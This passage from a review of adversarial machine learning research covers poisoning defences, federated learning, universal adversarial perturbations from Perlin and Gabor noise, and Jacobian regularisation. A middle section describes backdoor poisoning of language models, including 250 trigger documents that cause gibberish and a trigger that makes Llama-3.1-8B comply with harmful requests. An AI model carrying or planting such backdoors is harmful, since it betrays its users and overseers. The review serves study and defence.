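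### Letting the defence adjust

The 2017 experiments had another bias in the attacker's favour. Many learning algorithms use regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops a model from relying too heavily on a few examples. A setting called *λ* controls its strength. Earlier attacks used a fixed *λ* regardless of the amount of poison, but a developer who tunes it on clean data would probably choose a different value once the training set is poisoned.

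*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) included the defender's choice of the hyperparameter *λ* in the optimisation. The defender chooses *λ* to minimise the loss on a small trusted set, while the attacker, knowing how the defender will respond, chooses poison to maximise the damage. They tested logistic regression and deep networks on three image datasets. Fixing *λ* too low left the model fragile under attack, while fixing it too high reduced accuracy when there was no attack. When the defender learned *λ* from trusted data, it rose as the attacker added poison and reduced the attack's effect. Studies that used a fixed *λ* had therefore overstated the algorithms' vulnerability. In deep networks, using different values of *λ* for different layers could also help.

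Some models learn continuously from new data, so there is no finished training set to inspect. Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez (2019) proposed two defences for these models in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*. One measures each new point's impact on the classifier, and the other combines classifiers that learn at different speeds. The paper's experiments supported both.

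### Federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains the current model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. The server never receives the training examples, which protects privacy but also prevents it from filtering them. With ordinary averaging, a single bad client can ruin the shared model.

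Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, had the server check the updates instead. The server averages the clients' updates, measures how similar each one is to the average, and discards those whose similarity is too far from the median. It repeats this with the remaining clients until it finds no more updates to discard. Updates that are unusually close to the average are also suspicious, because colluding clients can pull the average towards their own updates by sending very large values.

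The server also counts each client's good updates, *a*, and bad updates, *b*. It estimates the chance that the client's next update will be good as *a*/(*a* + *b*), and gives the client less weight in the average when this is low. Both counts start at the same value, so a new client has a chance of one half. The server permanently blocks a client once it is at least 95% sure that the client's true rate of good updates is below one half. If both counts start at two, for example, five bad updates in a row are enough to block a new client. Smaller starting values catch bad clients sooner but make it easier to block an honest client by mistake.

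On four datasets, Muñoz-González and colleagues found this method more robust than two leading alternatives and faster to compute. It assumes that more than half the clients are good, so, like comparing sensors with their neighbours, it is weak when most of them are compromised. Clients may also have unusual data for innocent reasons. A hospital that treats a rare disease could be hard to distinguish from an attacker, although its data may be the most useful.

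### When poison fits better than clean data

Many defences assume that poisoned points fit the trained model worse than clean ones do. Carnerero Cano (2024) challenged this in his doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, which Lupu and Muñoz-González supervised and Imperial awarded in July 2024. He introduced "poisonability", which concerns how many poisoning points it takes before the clean and poisoned points have the same average error on the poisoned model. He worked it out for linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a line.

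A made-up example shows why the number can be small. Suppose the line must pass through the origin, and there are 100 clean points at *x* = 1, *y* = 0. An attacker adds ten points at *x* = 10, *y* = 10. Points further out have more leverage, so the best-fitting line now has a slope of about 0.91 and misses every point by about 0.91. With an eleventh poisoning point, the clean points fit worse than the poisoned ones, so a defender who discards the worst-fitting points would remove clean data. A filter based on the points' positions would easily catch this attack, but might miss a stealthier one.

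The thesis also covers stealthy attacks on regression, which leading defences failed to stop. Carnerero Cano proposed a defence that rejects points where the model's predictions are very uncertain, and it worked against stealthy attacks and large amounts of poisoned data.

### Poisoning language models

Most of this work dates from when researchers trained small classifiers on a few thousand examples and measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Controlling 15% of a modern language model's training text would mean writing billions of pages. The current concern is backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears. As the 2019 pGAN paper predicted, a large dataset doesn't give much protection against them.

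Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 reliably made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. This held even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

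The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results are serious, but producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive later safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened some of the backdoors. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an approach. It considers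 getting documents into the training data the harder task for attackers.

A fixed number of poisoned examples is also not enough for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. With this attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Larger models may even be more vulnerable. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily.

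Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can help the attacker. They told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

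Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it ambiguous whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. Regularisation favours the first reading, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule it out, which leaves Michael. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and *q* is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 and perfectly matched data, 5,000 poisoned examples give about 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain everything, since a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without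 clean data.

The effect also appears in a digit classifier much like those the Imperial group studied. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In another experiment, adding clean data raised a language model's rate of misaligned answers under a trigger prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. These results all come from small models, and nearly all the language-model experiments used a light form of fine-tuning, so they may not hold for the training of large models.

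If it does, defenders can't show that a batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone. Filters that compare each example with trusted ones, as in the 2018 defence, might well catch a patched 3 labelled as a 7, but they would find little to compare in a list of numbers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that marks where data came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing sources, so that it can't become a trigger. They have not yet tested this.

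## Single perturbations that fool image models on many inputs

To poison a model, an attacker must be able to alter its training data, whereas an evasion attack changes only the input. With images, the attacker usually makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, so that a person still recognises the picture but the model gets it wrong.

Most evasion attacks compute a separate change for each image, and that change may work only on that image. An attacker using this method on a live camera would have to compute a new change for every frame. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that causes errors when added to many different inputs, so the attacker can prepare it once, without knowing what the camera will film. The group at Imperial College London calls UAPs "more dangerous" on its research page because attackers can easily apply them at scale. Per-image changes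 still suit an attacker targeting a few particular images, and they are often harder to notice.

Early methods for computing universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) needed full access to the model. Co, de Maupeou, Lupu and Muñoz-González presented a method that did not need this access in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018, revised 2019).

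### Patterns from computer graphics

The team noticed that existing UAPs looked like procedural noise, which graphics software generates by formula to give surfaces a natural texture. They guessed that this noise might fool image models without further work.

To make Perlin noise, a program lays a grid over the image, gives each grid point a random slope and blends smoothly between the points. Co and colleagues then put the result through a sine wave, which turns the soft variation into distinct bands, a little like contour lines on a map. If *S*(*x*, *y*) is the smooth noise at a pixel, the pattern is

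*G*(*x*, *y*) = sin(2π*φS*(*x*, *y*)),

where a higher *φ* gives thinner bands. Three other numbers control *S*: the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid, and how many layers of finer detail the program adds.

Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch, scattered at random. Four settings control the size of the patch, the width of the stripes, their angle and how many directions they run in. Each image in these experiments has more than 100,000 values, so an attacker's search is much easier with only four numbers to choose.

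### One pattern or a thousand tries

The team tested five classifiers on 5,000 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object categories. They generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random settings, each of which could change a pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. For comparison, they generated 10,000 patterns of plain random noise at full strength.

One measure of success was universal evasion, the share of images that a model gets wrong when the attacker adds the same pattern to all of them. On the Inception v3 model, the best Perlin noise pattern reached 73.2%. The median pattern reached 57.7% for Perlin noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 27.0% for random noise.

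These rates include the 22.3% of images that Inception v3 misclassified without any perturbation. The median Perlin pattern therefore raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points and the most effective one by about 51, while random noise raised it by less than 5.

Input-specific evasion is the share of images on which at least one of the 1,000 patterns succeeds. It is bound to be higher than the rate for any single pattern, because the attacker gets 1,000 tries at each image. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 98.3% of inputs fooled, which is the input-specific rate for VGG-19, the weakest of the five models. The best single patterns fooled a model on up to about 90% of the images.

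The table shows error rates for all five models. The third column uses the same Perlin pattern throughout.

| Model | No noise | One Perlin pattern | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% |

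Some of the wrong labels name things that look like the added noise. With Perlin noise, one model classified a tabby cat as a shower curtain, and "brain coral" and "maze" were other common wrong labels. But for about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label accounted for no more than a tenth of the images, so most patterns don't work by looking like one particular object.

Co and colleagues suspected that the noise exploits simple features, such as edges and stripes, that networks detect in their first layers. If so, new models could have the same weakness, because developers often build them by reusing the first layers of an ImageNet model. The team left testing such models to future work.

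### Attacks that need few queries

An attacker can do better than choosing settings at random by using Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to estimate how well each untried setting would work and how uncertain that estimate is. It tries the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far, then updates its estimates. The attacker needs the model's outputs but not its code or parameters.

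The attacker searches for a universal pattern by counting how many images in a small collection the model gets wrong under each setting. With a collection of 50 images, the search found a Perlin pattern that fooled Inception v3 on 71.4% of the 5,000 test images, which would put it among the top 2% of random patterns. The search needed fewer than 100 trials, but each trial required running the model on the whole collection.

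Attacking one image at a time requires slightly more information, namely the probability the model gives each label. With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of the images Inception v3 originally classified correctly. Successful attacks took seven queries on average.

The paper claims a 100-fold improvement over the most efficient earlier attack, which averaged 888 queries with a limit of 10,000. When both attacks were limited to 1,000 queries, the new one averaged 8.4 and the older one 224, about a 27-fold difference. The new attack also succeeded on more images, 92.8% against 73.6%. With up to 10,000 queries, the older attack's success rate rose to 96.9%. The new attack gained little from extra queries, probably because four settings can't describe every harmful pattern.

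The noise also fooled YOLO v3, which finds and labels several objects in a picture. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, a standard score for this task. The model made fewer detections of people overall and missed many who were there, which would be a serious failure in a self-driving car.

The researchers acknowledged that a cap on pixel changes is an imperfect measure of what people notice. At the same cap, wide bands are easier to see than thin ones. The attack also gives little control over which wrong answer the model produces. Since the team added the noise directly to image files, these results don't establish that a printed or projected pattern would work as well.

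### The case against adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training*, call it "a partial solution". Lupu's group is more critical, arguing on its research page that the set of possible attacks is very large and that adversarial training "can only patch this attack surface with training examples". On this view, a model learns to resist the kinds of perturbation used in its training but remains vulnerable to new kinds.

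The models in the last two rows of the table differ only in their training, so comparing them tests this argument. Adversarial training lowered input-specific evasion by Perlin noise from 87.0% to 79.4%, a small gain for a defence meant to make the model robust. It helped more against the single pattern, cutting the error the noise added by about a third, from 38 points to 26.

But that pattern worked well on undefended models, which are most vulnerable to thin bands. The adversarially trained model was more vulnerable to wide ones. Co and colleagues suggested that the attacks used in its training had mostly produced fine detail, so the model had learned to resist only that. This fits the idea of a patch quite well, but the evidence comes from one model. Its developers had not trained it on procedural noise, and doing so might have closed this gap.

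The researchers preferred defences that make a model less sensitive to small changes of any kind. They first tried retraining Inception v3 with a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. This lowered average universal evasion by 13.2–16.9% for Perlin noise and 7.2–10.8% for Gabor noise, so the attack still mostly worked.

### Training on shapes instead of textures

Other researchers had found that ImageNet models rely more on texture than on shape, which would make the models vulnerable to noise that resembles texture. They had also built Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet pictures with irrelevant ones so that models have to learn shapes.

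Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested whether such training helps against UAPs in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019). They took four versions of ResNet-50 trained on different mixtures of the two datasets and, with full access to each, computed UAPs that changed pixel values by at most 10 out of 255. Each model got 88–93% of images wrong under its own UAP. Learning shapes did not remove the weakness, but it changed which patterns worked. With the UAP made for the ordinary model, the model trained purely on stylised images got only 48.3% of images wrong, compared with about 40% without any UAP.

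Since the models had different weaknesses, the team combined three of them by averaging their predictions. Accuracy under the worst UAP rose from about 8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 76%. However, they tested the combination on UAPs made for the individual models. An attacker who optimised a pattern against all three would probably do better. Co called the improvement from such combinations "marginal" in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks* (2022), which Lupu co-supervised.

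*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), by contrast, reports that a model trained on both datasets resisted per-image attacks better than one trained on ImageNet alone. But *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (2024) concludes that a stronger preference for shape "seems not to be the cure", and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that the models favoured texture.

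### Making models less sensitive

The group's main proposal is Jacobian regularisation. A model's Jacobian, *J*(*x*), is a table of how strongly each of its outputs responds to each pixel of the image *x*. For a small perturbation *δ*,

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *J*(*x*)*δ*,

so if the entries of *J* are small, no small *δ* can change the output much. During training, developers add a penalty to the usual loss:

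loss + (*λ*/2) × the average of ‖*J*(*x*)‖²,

where ‖*J*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squared entries and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't require anyone to guess which attacks will come.

Other researchers had already used the technique against per-image attacks in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). Both papers found that it worked better when combined with adversarial training. Co, David Martinez Rego and Lupu applied it to UAPs in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). They derived upper limits on how effective a UAP can be, based on the size of the Jacobian, and reported that the penalty made models up to four times as robust.

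A strong penalty also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. In *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks*, Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the lost accuracy by averaging several regularised models. They used a small network and two simple datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The table shows the best version of each approach, with its accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy under UAPs of several strengths.

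| Training | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Clothing, clean | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 31.9% | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Several models | 98.1% | 42.8% | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 31.2% |
| Both | 97.8% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 43.2% |

For digits this is an excellent tradeoff. For clothing, the combined method lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that it maintains clean accuracy. The team picked the best versions by giving clean and attacked accuracy equal weight, but most systems receive far more ordinary images than attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the combined method outperforms standard training on clothing only when more than about 18% of the images carry a UAP. An error that an attacker causes deliberately may be much more harmful than an ordinary one.

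The paper also gives a theoretical reason why averaging helps. If the entries of each model's Jacobian are independent random numbers with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then averaging *M* models reduces the expected square of an entry from *σ*² + *μ*² to *σ*²/*M* + *μ*². Adding models shrinks the variance term but leaves *μ*², the part the models share, unchanged. Real models trained on the same images are unlikely to be independent, and the Perlin pattern that worked on all five classifiers suggests that they have much in common.

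Co's thesis adds a detector that looks for signs of a UAP in the activity of a network's hidden layers. It works in real time and, according to the thesis, outperformed existing defences under realistic limits on time and computing power.

### Vision models since then

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021), from outside the group, replaced Perlin noise with Simplex and Worley noise, two other functions from computer graphics. Both produced stronger attacks on ImageNet and a second dataset, without sending the model any queries. An attacker facing a defence tuned to Perlin noise would therefore have other noise functions to try.

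One current defence builds a limit on sensitivity into the network, so that developers can prove that no input change below a certain size will alter a given answer. Fabio Brau, Giorgio Piras and colleagues review ten years of this work in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The approach is stricter than Jacobian regularisation, which only discourages sensitivity around the training images. But the position paper *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. For example, a proof about small pixel changes does not protect against a sticker on the road.

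Researchers don't regard the problem as solved. A list at Waseda University, compiled by an automatic classifier, contains 2,806 papers on adversarial examples from the year to September 2026. The count reflects interest in the topic and doesn't measure how vulnerable current models are. The group's percentages come from convolutional networks designed in 2018 or earlier, and its explanation for them depends partly on how such networks process images. The percentages may not apply to newer vision models with a different design.

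Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, may bring back some of the older attacks. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dagstuhl seminar on the security of language models that Lupu co-organised in November 2025. One of the seminar's working groups, which did not include Lupu, warned that vision and audio give attackers "new and more continuous domains". An attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount, but must change text by at least a whole character. The group also noted that how imperceptible an attack must be depends on where the model is used.

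Lupu's working group, which included Carnerero Cano, focused on the applications built around models rather than on individual models. It outlined a method that starts from the harm a business most needs to avoid and works back to the weaknesses that could cause it, much like his research on railways. The next steps are to identify who might exploit those weaknesses, including insiders, people who make mistakes, and hostile states, and to score each scenario by likelihood and severity.

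The group suggested two ways to view the result, one that considers only the attacker's easiest route and one that combines the risk from all routes. In the earlier example of a server with two weaknesses, the first gives a risk of 0.72 and the second 0.748. The difference is small there but could be large for an application with dozens of moderately difficult routes and no easy one.
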